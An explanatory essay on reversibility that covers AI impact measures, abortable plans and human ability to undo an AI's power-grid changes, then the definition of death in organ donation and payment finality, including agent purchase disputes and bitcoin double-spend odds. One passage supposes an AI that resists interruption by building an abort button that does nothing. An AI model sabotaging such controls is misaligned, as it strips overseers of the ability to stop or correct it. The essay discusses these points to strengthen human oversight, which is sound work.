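An agent that can reverse an action may have no reason to do so. In an example from the paper on future tasks, an agent opens the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Some penalties compare each action with doing nothing at that step. Under these, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the agent avoids no penalty by closing the door. The paper recommends comparing with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start, which gives the agent a reason to close the door.

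### What others can still do

In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) respond to the focus on the agent's own abilities by adding other agents' expected rewards to its own, with weights that determine how much each counts. In one of their examples, an agent takes a tool from a shared shed and carries it around for its entire shift, long after it has finished using it. The agent could return the tool at any moment, but nobody else can use it until then. Counting others' rewards gives the agent a reason to return it. However, they acknowledge that under one version of this approach, an agent might still cause harm and do just enough good to make up for it.

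Klassen and colleagues measure other agents' abilities more directly. They count the goals that another agent could achieve on its own before the acting agent carried out its plan but can't afterwards.

In their main example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square of the map it touches. Animals can't enter an oily square. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck takes the direct route, the oil blocks all three goals, so the plan scores 3. But the truck can clean up to three squares, and if it cleans the right ones on its way, only the wood remains out of reach and the score falls to 1.

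The truck gets credit only for the cleaning it does before its plan ends, because the animals then have to manage with their own abilities, which don't include cleaning.

Klassen and colleagues also computed a plan that made as few unnecessary changes as possible. It made 13 instead of 17 but still blocked all three animal goals. Finding the plan that blocked only one goal took 38 seconds, compared with half a second for ordinary planning.

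A goal can also remain achievable but take more effort. The raccoon can still reach the fountain after the partial clean-up, but not by its original route. Klassen and colleagues score this separately by counting the goals that agents can no longer achieve by following their existing plans. The partial clean-up gets 2 on that score instead of 1.

Their measure can test whether a particular party could reverse an action if "return to the earlier state" is included among that party's goals. If the goal becomes unachievable for the engineers but not for the AI, then of the two, only the AI can reverse the action. The test is limited because the measure covers only what others can do immediately after the plan, assumes that they wait for the agent to finish, and requires someone to list their possible goals. It also counts a goal as achievable if a suitable plan exists, even if the party doesn't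 know the plan.

People's ability to stop an AI may need protection separate from limits on the AI's impact. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives an agent one objective for preserving access to its off-switch and another for low impact, based on attainable utility preservation. But switching off an AI doesn't undo what it has started.

### Abortable plans

Suppose someone tells an AI to paint a car pink, and it builds microscopic machines that copy themselves and do the painting. Switching off the AI may not affect the machines. In *Abortable plans*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) proposes that the AI should design them from the start so that a single "abort" instruction makes them and all their copies destroy themselves. The Arbital page adds that the abort plan and whatever the AI has already done of the original plan should together have as little impact as possible.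 Any paint already on the car would presumably stay there, so aborting limits the consequences without fully restoring the earlier state.

Under the fictional design rules, people should also be able to abort the machines and plans the AI makes, one by one or all together. The rules illustrate why with the fable of a broom enchanted to fill a cauldron. An off-switch on that broom is of little use if it has already animated other brooms that have no off-switch.

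For the power grid, the AI could work out a safe sequence for reversing its changes before it makes any. The engineers could test the sequence in their own simulator and store it on a computer that the AI can't alter. If the new settings caused trouble, the engineers would only have to notice the problem and start the stored sequence, even if the AI was off or disagreed with them. They would keep the access and authority to reverse the changes, using know-how the AI had supplied in advance.

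The engineers would still depend on the AI having planned correctly. If its model leaves out the weak power line, the stored sequence may overload that line. But they have a chance to find the flaw before anything goes wrong, and checking a sequence may be much easier than inventing one. The fictional rules similarly recommend that people do whatever vital parts of the AI's thinking they can, as long as this doesn't slow the AI down too much.

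An abort plan can also become outdated. If the operator connects a new factory to the grid, the old plan may no longer be safe, and someone has to prepare a new one. If only the AI can do that, the operator still depends on it, though not in the middle of an emergency.

Stopping self-copying machines may require a near-perfectly reliable self-destruct mechanism. If there are a billion machines and the mechanism fails in one in a million, a thousand will survive. If the survivors still copy themselves and double in number every hour, there will be a billion again in about 20 hours, perhaps all with the same fault.

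An AI that didn't want people to interrupt it could also build an abort button that does nothing. People therefore need to test the button, preferably on a small scale and with the AI switched off. This is stricter than Yudkowsky's requirement, which allows the AI a small amount of further action after the instruction to abort.

### Naming the reversing party

Whether to count the AI depends on what the claim of reversibility is for. If an engineer is choosing the quickest way to correct a typing error, it makes sense to include the AI's abilities. If the operator is deciding whether the AI may change the grid without asking, it makes much less sense, because the operator wants protection against the AI being wrong. The same action can pass one test and fail the other, so a definition should include the reversing party:

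*An action is reversible by a party, using stated means, if that party could restore the earlier state with those means alone, with an acceptable probability given that the action was wrong.*

The means include any tools, access, authority, money and help from others that the party needs. By this definition, at best only the AI can reverse the original grid adjustment, using its own model and controls, and with the invented figures its chance of success is only 40%. If the engineers have a stored sequence that they have tested with the AI switched off, they can use it to reverse the adjustment for as long as the sequence still matches the grid.

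## Not reversed or not reversible: the definition of death

Sometimes people could reverse a change but never will. In US medicine, the difference between "cannot" and "will not" affects when surgeons may remove a patient's organs.

Under the Uniform Determination of Death Act of 1981, a model law for US states, a person is dead when either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain have irreversibly stopped. The Act doesn't define "irreversible". McGee and Gardiner, who write about how the law describes death, think the word may have become the legal term only by chance.

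A separate norm, the *dead donor rule*, allows surgeons to take vital organs only from people who are already dead. *Donation after cardiocirculatory death* (Joffe, Carcillo and colleagues, 2011) describes how hospitals try to follow it when a patient isn't brain dead. Once the patient or family has decided to end life support, doctors withdraw it and wait for the patient's circulation to stop. They wait another two to ten minutes, depending on the hospital and country, then declare death. Surgeons begin removing the organs immediately, because organs without a blood supply deteriorate. According to OPTN (2026), the network that runs the US transplant system, the number of people who donated organs this way rose from 943 in 2010 to 7,283 in 2024, or from 12% to 43% of all deceased donors.

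Suppose a donor's circulation stops at 2:00 p.m., a doctor declares him dead at 2:05, and existing treatments could restart his circulation until, say, 2:30. The surgeons start operating while resuscitation might still succeed, so it's unclear how the loss of circulation can already be irreversible.

### Bernat's defence of permanence

The neurologist James Bernat argues that doctors need to establish only that the loss is *permanent*. *The Concept of Death and Deceased Organ Donation* gives his definitions of a loss of function as irreversible if no known technology can restore the function, and permanent if the function will not return, either by itself or through treatment. Every irreversible loss is therefore permanent, but a permanent loss may be one that doctors could have reversed.

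In *The Debate over Death Determination in DCD* (Bernat, 2010), he argues as follows:

1. After a few minutes, the donor's circulation will not restart by itself.
2. Nobody will restart it, because the donor has a do-not-resuscitate order.
3. The loss is therefore permanent, and it will soon become irreversible.
4. Doctors use the same standard for other patients with such orders, and the Act tells them to follow accepted medical standards.

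He concludes that permanence is a valid stand-in for irreversibility, but concedes that, strictly speaking, donors are not unequivocally dead until the loss is irreversible.

Step 1 depends on evidence that was thin when Joffe and colleagues reviewed it in 2011. The five old studies behind the usual claim included only five patients whose heart tracings had definitely continued for more than two minutes after the heart stopped. Even if none of the five hearts restarted, the true rate of restarting could have been as high as 45% (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Bernat cites a broader review of patients whose hearts stopped after doctors withdrew life support, in which electrical activity returned in a few cases but circulation in none. Joffe and colleagues point to at least 32 reports of circulation returning by itself, but all of these followed failed attempts at resuscitation, which may have contributed.

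Hospitals have also disagreed about how long to wait. In 2007, *The ethics of donation and transplantation* listed waits of 2 minutes in Pittsburgh, 5 in Canada and 20 in Sweden.

### Marquis's objection

Don Marquis, whose *Are DCD Donors Dead?* (2010) prompted Bernat's reply, objects that permanence, unlike irreversibility, depends on what people decide to do. Joffe and colleagues quote his example of Joe, whose heart stops while he is standing next to a doctor named Fred. Fred could revive him but does nothing, because Joe is a rival. If a permanent loss of circulation is enough for death, Joe was dead as soon as he collapsed, and Fred did nothing wrong, since nobody has a duty to resuscitate someone who is already dead.

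The same reasoning applies to the donor. If his circulation stopped for good at 2:00, the loss was permanent from 2:00, and the five-minute wait only gave the doctors evidence of it.

Defenders of permanence can reply that Fred wronged Joe, whereas the donor's doctors are respecting his wishes. Marquis answers that moral rules don't change what is physically possible. It would be wrong to smash someone's fine china, but the china is still fragile. Joffe and colleagues also borrow a comparison from Robert Truog, who imagines three patients in the same physical condition. The first is a donor, and doctors declare him dead. They are trying to resuscitate the second, so she counts as alive. The third was going to be a donor, but after five minutes his parents change their minds and demand resuscitation, so he counts as alive too. If death is a state of the body, all three should have the same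 status.

Marquis seems to be right about what "irreversible" means, and Bernat largely grants the point. But this doesn't show that donors would benefit from a longer wait. If nobody is going to intervene, waiting from 2:05 until 2:30 doesn't improve the donor's chances, and it damages the organs. The choice of word matters more to the family. If a doctor tells them at 2:05 that the donor is dead, they may not realise that someone could still try to restart his heart if they changed their minds.

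### Which means of reversal count

"Cannot" is ambiguous even apart from anyone's intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* illustrates this with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood and pumps it round the body. Doctors may be unable to reverse a cardiac arrest with ECMO because their hospital doesn't have the machine or because the patient refused resuscitation. Or they may know that it wouldn't change the outcome.

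Cole argues in *The reversibility of death* (1992) that "irreversible" has weaker and stronger readings, and that every plausible one has unacceptable consequences. He objects that medical definitions are meant to combine the advantages of both. Doctors can be certain that a loss is irreversible in a weak sense, but this doesn't show that they have no duty to try to help the patient. That conclusion follows from a strong reading, on which nothing could help.

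The readings differ in which means of reversal they count. The table applies four of these readings to a donor in a well-equipped hospital five minutes after his circulation stopped, a body six hours after death by ordinary standards, and a cremated body. It assumes that the donor's circulation won't restart by itself and that no present treatment could revive the six-hour body.

| Means that count | Donor after five minutes | Body after six hours | Ashes |
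|---|---|---|---|
| The body's own | Dead | Dead | Dead |
| Any present means | Not dead | Dead | Dead |
| Any future means | Not dead | Nobody knows yet | Dead |
| Any possible means | Not dead | Not dead, if the brain's structure is recoverable | Dead |

If death must be irreversible, counting more means of reversal can reduce the number of people who qualify as dead but never increase it. *The problematic role of 'irreversibility' in the definition of death* points out that if only the body's own means count, people come back from the dead every hour, because medical staff revive patients who could not have recovered on their own.

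If "irreversible" means irreversible with the means available at the time, death can depend on location. Suppose two hikers' hearts stop in the same way, one beside a hospital with an ECMO machine and the other on a remote mountain. If only equipment within reach counts, the hiker on the mountain is dead and the other isn't. Counting equipment anywhere in the world removes this difference, but the answer still depends on the date, because a condition that was irreversible in 1950 may be treatable now.

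If any future means of reversal count, a doctor today would need to know what medicine will be able to do in a century. In *Pro/con ethics debate* (Whetstine, Streat and colleagues, 2005), the intensive care doctor Stephen Streat argues that, strictly, one can call a situation irreversible only after every way of reversing it has failed. He adds that trying them all on a donor who had refused resuscitation would be morally repugnant.

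Mike Darwin, another contributor to that debate, discusses the reading on which any possible means of reversal count. On this reading, a person is dead only when nobody could, even in principle, recover the brain structures that hold memory and personality. Darwin compares the brain to a cookbook. A patient reader can reassemble a torn cookbook from its pieces, but if someone burns it and stirs the ashes, the recipes are gone. Few if any of the patients whom doctors declare dead would meet this standard at that moment. Darwin still recommends using permanence in practice, because waiting for the brain to decay would be impractical and inhumane.

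Cole avoids these problems by denying that irreversibility is part of the ordinary concept of death. People can talk about someone returning from the dead without contradicting themselves. *"Irreversibility" and the Modern Understanding of Death* (Fortunato, 2013) reports Tom Tomlinson's objection that Cole gives too much moral weight to a mere logical possibility. Tomlinson argues that nobody should refuse to transplant a brain-dead patient's organs just because a medical breakthrough is conceivable.

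In *Death and Irreversibility* (2020), Gligorov distinguishes what people can imagine from what biology allows. She argues that biological death involves processes that are *currently* irreversible, and that imagining a future treatment doesn't undermine today's criteria. This seems the most workable reading, because doctors can apply it with the knowledge they have. However, it means that calling a process "irreversible" requires specifying a date and the means available.

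The donor's doctors rely on the claim that nobody is going to restart his circulation, because he refused resuscitation. That claim is true, even though someone could restart it at 2:05 p.m. with the hospital's equipment. Anyone who calls a loss irreversible should therefore specify the time, the means of reversal, and whether anyone intends to use those means.

### The pig experiments

Two experiments on pigs show how new equipment can change what is reversible. *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours post-mortem* (Vrselja and colleagues, 2019) describes connecting the brains of pigs slaughtered for food to a system called BrainEx four hours after death. The system pumped an oxygen-carrying fluid through the brains' blood vessels for six hours. The vessels responded to drugs, cells used oxygen and sugar, and nerve cells in slices of the tissue could still fire. Untreated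 brains decayed over the same period.

As Gligorov notes, BrainEx did not restore any global brain activity that could lead to perception or consciousness. But the fluid contained a drug that dampens nerve activity, and the researchers were ready to use anaesthetic if signs of awareness appeared. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the brains could have recovered such activity without the drug.

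Andrijevic and colleagues extended the method to whole bodies in *Cellular recovery after prolonged warm ischaemia of the whole body* (2022). They stopped the hearts of anaesthetised pigs, left the bodies for an hour, and then circulated a mixture of blood and a protective fluid through them for six hours. Compared with ECMO, this restored blood flow more fully and left less tissue damage. Some cellular repair processes resumed in the heart, liver and kidneys. The pigs did not regain consciousness, and the researchers found no organised electrical activity in their brains.

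Both teams recovered some functions of cells and organs, but neither brought an animal back to life or restored its functioning as a whole. Whether they reversed anything depends on how closely the restored state must match the original. The results are a reason to doubt that all brain cells are beyond recovery within minutes of losing their blood supply, but they don't show that anyone could revive a person after an hour, let alone four.

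### The attempt to change the law

The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for US states, set up a committee in 2021 to update the Act. *The Uniform Determination of Death Act is Being Revised* (2022) lists questions for the committee, and the first is whether to replace "irreversible" with "permanent". One option in the commission's June 2023 draft, *Determination of Death Act* (2023), kept "irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions", and the other changed "irreversible" to "permanent".

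The committee chose neither and paused its work indefinitely in September 2023, so the model Act still uses the word "irreversible", although doctors commonly test for permanence. The committee's reasons for pausing, quoted in the Wikipedia article *Uniform Determination of Death Act*, included inertia, the political climate and the range of views among those affected. Much of the disagreement concerned brain death. According to a later commentary, *The Enigma of Brain Death*, it became clear during the deliberations that biological life can continue for years after a diagnosis of brain death, contrary to the science behind the original Act.

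### Restarting a donor's circulation

A newer procedure, *normothermic regional perfusion* (NRP), makes even the claim of permanence harder to defend. Doctors declare a donor dead after circulation stops, and minutes later they use a pump to restore blood flow to the organs inside the body. They clamp the vessels that lead to the head so that blood doesn't reach the brain. The procedure keeps organs in better condition and could increase the number available. NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026) reports that more than 109,000 Americans are waiting for a transplant.

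The bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross told NPR that NRP violates the dead donor rule. She argues that doctors declare circulatory death on the assumption that nobody will try to restore the circulation, and NRP restores it.

Bernat had already answered a similar objection about heart transplants, that the donor's loss wasn't irreversible if the heart beats again in another person. He replied that death depends on the donor's circulation, which never resumes, and not on the heart. Australian law refers to the irreversible cessation of circulation "in the body", and McGee and Gardiner suggest that lawmakers may have added those words to prevent this objection. But neither Bernat's reply nor the Australian wording helps with NRP, because the pump restarts circulation in the donor's own body. If the surgeons already plan to use the pump when death is declared, the loss of circulation isn't even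 permanent.

Defenders can instead say that only the brain's circulation matters. Dalle Ave and Bernat (2017), in *Donation after brain circulation determination of death*, take this view and require that no blood flow to the brain resume after the declaration. This position is coherent, but it changes which function has to be lost, since the Act's wording on circulation doesn't mention the brain. The philosopher Govert den Hartogh (2019), in *When are you dead enough to be a donor?*, argues that neither the meaning of "death" nor biology can settle which functions count, so people have to stipulate them. He proposes the capacities for consciousness and for breathing without help.

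If death depends only on the brain's circulation, a donor's status as dead also depends on whether the clamps keep blood from reaching the brain. OPTN's *Ensuring Safety and Reliability in Normothermic Regional Perfusion Protocols* (2025) reports verified cases in which blood unintentionally reached the brain, though it describes them as extremely rare. Claire Morgan, a transplant surgeon who reported such cases, told NPR that her colleagues had seen signs of life.

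On 6 November 2026, OPTN's board approved the first national rules for NRP, to take effect on 6 December. Surgeons must clamp the vessels and open them above the clamps, so that any blood that gets past drains away before reaching the brain. The rules also recommend against giving donors paralysing drugs, which could hide movement. Morgan doubts that this adds much protection, and critics say most surgeons already clamp and open the vessels. The rules make it less likely that blood will reach a donor's brain by accident, but they don't settle whether someone whose circulation doctors intend to restart was dead when they declared death.

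## Payments: reversal windows, final settlement and blockchain reversals

Banks can nearly always change a balance back, so whether a payment can be reversed depends mostly on the rules about who may reverse it, for how long, on what grounds and at whose expense.

If the wholesaler's agent paid the $18,000 by company card, the manager could ask the card issuer to dispute the charge. If it used an instant bank transfer, she would probably have to ask the supplier to send the money back. If it paid in bitcoin, no bank or card company could retrieve the money for her. *Finality* is the point after which a payment system's rules no longer allow a transaction to be reversed, and these three systems reach it in different ways.

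### A disputed card payment

Suppose Maya pays an online shop $400 for a bicycle with a Visa card. The shop promises delivery by 15 March, but the bicycle doesn't arrive. She can ask for a *chargeback*, in which her bank takes the money back from the shop's bank, which then takes it from the shop. The table shows how long the process can take if everyone uses all the time allowed.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed | Latest date |
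|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute the charge | Maya, through her bank | 120 days from expected delivery | 13 July |
| Respond with evidence | The shop, through its bank | 30 days | 12 August |
| Reject the response ("pre-arbitration") | Maya's bank | 30 days | 11 September |
| Accept or refuse liability | The shop's bank | 30 days | 11 October |
| Ask Visa for a ruling | Maya's bank | 10 days | 21 October |

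Visa (2016) set out these stages when it redesigned the process, and Chargebacks911's *Chargeback Rules Knowledge Guide* gives the same limits of 30 and 10 days. The 120-day limit is longer than US law requires. The Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974 guarantees cardholders at least 60 days, according to the payment processor PaymentCloud.

Maya's bank usually credits her account early on, so for most of this time the banks and the shop are arguing about who will bear the loss. By default, the shop loses the $400 and pays a fee. If the shop has gone bankrupt, its bank has to pay instead. Maya can still claim in that case, and Visa's *Updates and Clarifications to Dispute Rule Language* confirms that her 120 days still run from the last date she expected the goods.

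If a thief uses Maya's card and the shop has confirmed the buyer's identity through an approved check, Maya's bank normally bears the loss. US law also limits how much Maya can lose to unauthorised payments. *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives the usual caps as $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards, if she notifies her bank in time.

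A party can have a good case and still find it too expensive to pursue. Visa has charged $600 for an arbitration ruling since April 2025, according to Chargeflow, a company that helps merchants fight chargebacks, and the losing side normally pays. A shop disputing a $400 chargeback therefore loses $400 if it gives in before arbitration, but $1,000 if it fights and loses. Fighting is worthwhile only if its chance of winning is above 60%, so a shop that thinks it has an even chance should give up.

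A chargeback is a compensating transaction, which offsets the original payment without erasing it. If Maya gets a chargeback for a bicycle she bought, her statement will show both the payment and the credit, and the bicycle may be in a courier's depot.

### When an AI agent buys the wrong thing

Suppose Maya lets an AI agent spend up to $500 with travel companies, and it books a flight on the wrong day. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, uses a similar case to show why such disputes are awkward. The card was valid, the agent stayed within its limit and the airline sold the ticket the agent requested. Maya's bank can see what the agent spent, but it may have no record of what she told the agent to book. Bankers discussed this gap at an industry conference in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

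Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) describes Visa's rules for agent purchases in the edition of 24 October 2026. A registered agent provider may buy only within the criteria that the cardholder has set. A separate clause makes the cardholder responsible for any action the provider takes, as if she had made the payment herself. If the agent breaks her criteria, the provider has violated Visa's rules, but she is still responsible for the purchase. Visa can expel the provider from its programme, but this doesn't return the cardholder's money. The rules contain no separate procedure for disputes about agents, and Visa hasn't explained how a bank should weigh the responsibility clause when a customer complains.

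US law may not protect her either. The federal rule for credit cards defines unauthorised use as use by someone without actual, implied or apparent authority, and the rule for debit cards excludes transfers by someone the customer gave access to. A customer who gives an agent her card has arguably given it authority. But regulators have not applied these definitions to AI agents, so it is unclear whether the legal caps on her losses cover the flight.

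Maya could instead complain that the ticket was "not as described", the nearest available category. TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this* points out that this gives customers an incentive to relabel their agent's mistakes as the seller's. The airline would then bear the loss unless it could show that it delivered what the agent ordered. That may be difficult, because merchants usually defend themselves with evidence that a person browsed, compared and clicked "buy", and an agent leaves little such evidence.

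Companies have tried two ways to deal with mistaken purchases by AI agents. American Express announced in April 2026 that it would protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by a registered agent's mistake, though it did not say how it would treat the merchants. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which opened to some US subscribers in November 2026, asks the user to approve the seller, items and amount before each purchase, and asks again if a key detail changes. Requiring approval is the more reliable protection, but only if users read what they approve, and it makes the agent much less convenient. Chargeflow (2026) found no law in force in the US, the EU or the UK that was written for agent purchases, although the EU has a proposal for one.

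### Why banks want payments to be final

A longer reversal window does not always make a payment more useful, as banks learned in 1974. On 26 June, the German authorities closed Herstatt, a bank in Cologne, after the German business day had ended but while New York was still open. Several banks had already paid Herstatt in Deutschmarks that day and never received the dollars due in return. American Banker's *Bankhaus Herstatt Icon of Systemic Risk* (2011) puts the total losses from the failure at about $620 million.

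New York's banks responded by making payments easier to reverse. From 1 July, a bank could recall a payment until the morning of the next business day. *BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt* (Norman, 2015) describes what happened next. London's main banks refused to accept continental banks' payments if they were conditional on a New York payment going through. Their chairman asked New York to drop the right of recall because the uncertainty was spreading to London, and the Dutch bankers' association sent a similar request a week later.

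Yet banks were recalling only two or three payments a day. The damage came mostly from the possibility of recall, since a bank that had received dollars couldn't safely pass them on until the next morning. It is hard to say how much of the trouble came from the recall rule. One London bank reported that finding a six-month deposit now took half a day instead of five minutes, but it blamed Herstatt's failure in general, and banks had good reason to be nervous about each other that month even without the rule.

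Reversal becomes more dangerous when banks offset their payments against each other. Suppose that in one day Bank A owes Bank B $100 million, B owes C $90 million, and C owes A $80 million. If they settle only the differences, A pays $20 million, and B and C each receive $10 million. If A fails before settlement and its liquidator cancels all payments to and from A, the only debt left is the $90 million that B owes C. B expected to receive $10 million but now has to pay $90 million. If it can't, it may fail too, even though its own payments were sound.

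The European Union's *Directive 98/26/EC* (1998), known as the Settlement Finality Directive, protects payment orders from being reversed when a participant in a payment system becomes insolvent. Orders that enter a protected system before insolvency proceedings open are enforceable and bind third parties, including the liquidator. Each system's rules define a moment after which nobody may revoke an order. Insolvency law often lets a liquidator challenge transactions from a "suspect period" before the failure, but, as Albu explains in the trade publication The Paypers, this doesn't apply to orders in a protected system. Even an order that enters after proceedings have opened can be enforceable if the system carries it out the same business day and the system's operator neither knew nor should have known about the insolvency.

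The international standard is Principle 8 of the *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures* from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks. Under this principle, a system should provide clear and certain final settlement by the end of the day a payment is due, and during the day where necessary or preferable.

After a payment becomes final, the payer can still have a legal claim to the money. The Directive's preamble preserves claims arising from the underlying deal, for example after a fraud or a technical error, as long as nobody unwinds the offsetting or revokes the order. If the wholesaler paid its supplier through a protected system, the payment would be final, but the wholesaler could still sue for $18,000. Chargebacks are compatible with finality for the same reason. Maya's bank leaves the original settlement between the banks in place and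 collects a new payment in the other direction, so any bank that relied on the first payment is unaffected.

Finality also did not protect the banks that had paid Herstatt, and if anything it locked in their losses. Their problem was that one half of an exchange became final before the other. The remedy is *payment versus payment*, in which a system completes both halves or neither, much like a database transaction. Central Banking's *More than $1.4tn of daily FX trades face Herstatt risk* reports a BIS study in which this method completely removed the risk for only about a third of currency trades.

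### Repaying the victim while the transfer stands

Most instant bank transfers in the UK go through the Faster Payments system. They arrive within seconds, and the sender has no right to recall them. This suits criminals who trick people into sending money themselves, for example by posing as a builder and emailing a false account number. In the UK, this type of fraud is called authorised push payment fraud.

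One remedy would have been a right to take the money back, but by the time a victim complains, the criminal has usually moved it. Since 7 October 2024, the UK has required banks and other payment firms to repay the victim out of their own money. The rules, as set out in the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025), answer the same questions as the chargeback rules, but in a different way:

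- *Who can claim:* individuals, very small businesses and charities.
- *On what grounds:* someone deceived them about whom they were paying or what for. Disputes with a genuine seller do not count, and neither do international payments.
- *For how long:* 13 months from the last payment to the fraudster.
- *How quickly:* the victim's bank must repay within five business days. It can pause the clock while it waits for information, but it must close the claim within 35.
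- *How much:* up to £85,000 per claim, minus an optional excess of up to £100.
- *At whose expense:* the victim's bank and the bank that received the money pay half each.

Suppose Tom sends £10,000 to a fraudster posing as a builder. His bank deducts the full £100 excess, repays him £9,900 and collects £4,950 from the bank that held the fraudster's account. If Tom's bank waives the excess, it pays him £10,000 but still collects only £4,950. Both banks now have a reason to prevent fraud. Previously, the receiving bank lost nothing by giving criminals accounts.

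A bank can refuse to repay a customer if it proves they were grossly negligent. It can't refuse on that ground, or deduct the excess, if the customer's vulnerability played a part in the fraud. A UK wholesaler could not use the scheme to recover an agent's payment on an unapproved invoice from a genuine supplier. The wholesaler would probably be too large a business to qualify, and in any case the supplier would not have deceived anyone.

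In the first 18 months, victims with valid claims got back £316 million, or 88% of their losses, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). Banks closed 82% of claims within five business days and 98% within 35. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, puts the reimbursement rate at 65%, up from 54% before the rules. This rate is lower than the regulator's because it also covers losses outside the rules, such as money that victims sent to their own accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges.

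Frontier also found that losses to these scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, while firms' other costs rose by £44–56 million. The rules applied to every firm at once, so Frontier had no comparison group and can't say how much of the fall the rules caused. Losses fell most at the firms with the worst records, as one would expect if the rules were working. Some criminals may have switched to frauds that the rules don't cover.

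Guaranteed repayment might make people careless. The regulator sees no sign of this, and banks rejected only 3% of claims for lack of caution. However, a survey that Frontier cites found that just 24% of consumers knew about the policy, so it couldn't have made most people less careful. The risk may grow as more people learn about the policy.

The scheme handles disagreements between the two banks less well. The victim's bank alone decides whether a claim is valid, then bills the receiving bank for half. Grant Thornton's *APP fraud reimbursement scheme impact on payments firms* notes that the receiving bank has no formal way to contest the decision. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a consultation on changes for December 2026 and a decision for May 2027. The consultation covers claims that take longer than 35 business days, among other things.

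### How final is a bitcoin payment?

Bitcoin has no bank that could refund a payment. Thousands of computers keep copies of a *blockchain*, a record of transactions grouped into blocks, each of which builds on the one before. Computers called miners compete to add the next block, and one succeeds about every ten minutes. If two versions of the chain exist, everyone follows the one that took the most computing work to produce. A recent payment can therefore disappear if a version of the chain without it overtakes the one that contains it.

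In the 2008 Bitcoin paper, Satoshi Nakamoto calculates how likely a deliberate attempt to reverse a payment is to succeed. Suppose a buyer pays a car dealer in bitcoin and secretly starts mining another version of the chain in which the same coins go back to him. The dealer hands over the keys once miners have built a certain number of blocks, starting with the one that contains the payment. The buyer then tries to catch up and release his own version. If he controls a share *q* of the computing power, with *q* less than half, and is *n* blocks behind, his chance of ever catching up is (*q*/(1 − *q*))^*n*. With 10% of the power, his chance is 1/9 from one block behind and 1/81 from two.

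The buyer will probably have mined a few blocks while the dealer waited, so Nakamoto averages the risk over the possible numbers of blocks. He assumes the honest miners took exactly the expected time to mine theirs. Meni Rosenfeld later allowed that time to vary, which gives somewhat higher risks. The table shows both results for an attacker with 10% of the computing power.

| Blocks the dealer waits for | Approximate time | Attack succeeds (Nakamoto) | Attack succeeds (Rosenfeld) |
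|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | 20.5% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 20 minutes | 5.1% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 30 minutes | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 50 minutes | 0.09% | 0.18% |
| 6 | 1 hour | 0.02% | 0.06% |

This is *probabilistic finality*, meaning that the chance of reversal shrinks with every block but never reaches zero, and the recipient decides when it is small enough. A café might accept a payment at once, whereas the car dealer should wait an hour. The risk also depends heavily on the attacker's share of the computing power. By Nakamoto's formula, getting the risk below 0.1% takes 5 blocks if the attacker has 10%, 24 blocks at 30%, and 340 blocks, or more than two days, at 45%. An attacker with more than half always catches up eventually.

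Only an attacker can reverse a payment in this way. An honest customer whose car never arrives can get the money back only if the dealer chooses to return it, however many blocks have been added since the payment.

Ethereum, the second-largest blockchain, used a similar system until 2022. It now relies on *validators*, who deposit ether, its currency, as a guarantee of good behaviour and vote on which blocks are valid. About every six minutes they vote on a checkpoint. A checkpoint becomes final once validators with two-thirds of the deposits have backed it and then the next one, normally about 13 minutes after its block appeared.

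The chance that a Bitcoin payment will be reversed falls with time, while Ethereum relies more on making reversal expensive. Reversing a final Ethereum checkpoint would require validators with two-thirds of the deposited ether to vote for a conflicting one. Any two such majorities must overlap, so validators with at least a third of all deposited ether would have voted for both checkpoints. The system can detect this and destroy their deposits. If validators had deposited 36 million ether worth $3,000 each, the culprits would lose at least 12 million ether, or $36 billion.

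### Reversing a theft on a blockchain

The people who run either system's software can still reverse a final payment by agreeing to change the software. They have considered doing this after several large thefts, and the results have depended on how far the stolen money had moved.

In June 2016, an attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million, from The DAO, an investment fund run by a program on Ethereum. The program's rules kept the stolen ether locked for about a month, which gave the community time to debate a response. On 20 July, most miners adopted new software that moved the ether in The DAO and its offshoots, including the stolen part, into a contract from which investors could withdraw their money. The change, known as a *hard fork*, altered only those balances and did not erase anyone else's transactions.

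In an informal vote weighted by ether held, about 87% had favoured the fork, but the voters held only a small fraction of all ether. Opponents argued that a blockchain was worthless if a majority could overrule its record, and some of them kept running the old software. Their version survives as Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed. Everyone who held ether before the fork now had coins on both chains. For a while, someone who received a payment on one chain could copy it onto the other, and several exchanges lost coins this way.

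The reversal on Sui, a newer blockchain, was quicker and more targeted. In May 2025, an attacker took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs on Sui. The attacker moved about $60 million to Ethereum before Sui's validators began to ignore all transactions from the attacker's addresses, which froze the remaining $160 million or so. A week later, validators representing about 91% of the deposits voted for an upgrade that moved the frozen money, without the attacker's signature, to an account jointly controlled by Cetus, the Sui Foundation and a security firm. Cetus covered much of the rest from its reserves and a loan from the foundation.

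Again, no bystander lost a transaction, but critics objected to the validators having the power to block transactions at all. Justin Bons, who runs the investment firm Cyber Capital, accused them of colluding to censor transactions. The validators used this power against a thief, but they could also use it to freeze a dissident's account or to carry out a government's orders. Defenders could reply that the vote was public and the case was clear, which is true, though the freeze came before any vote.

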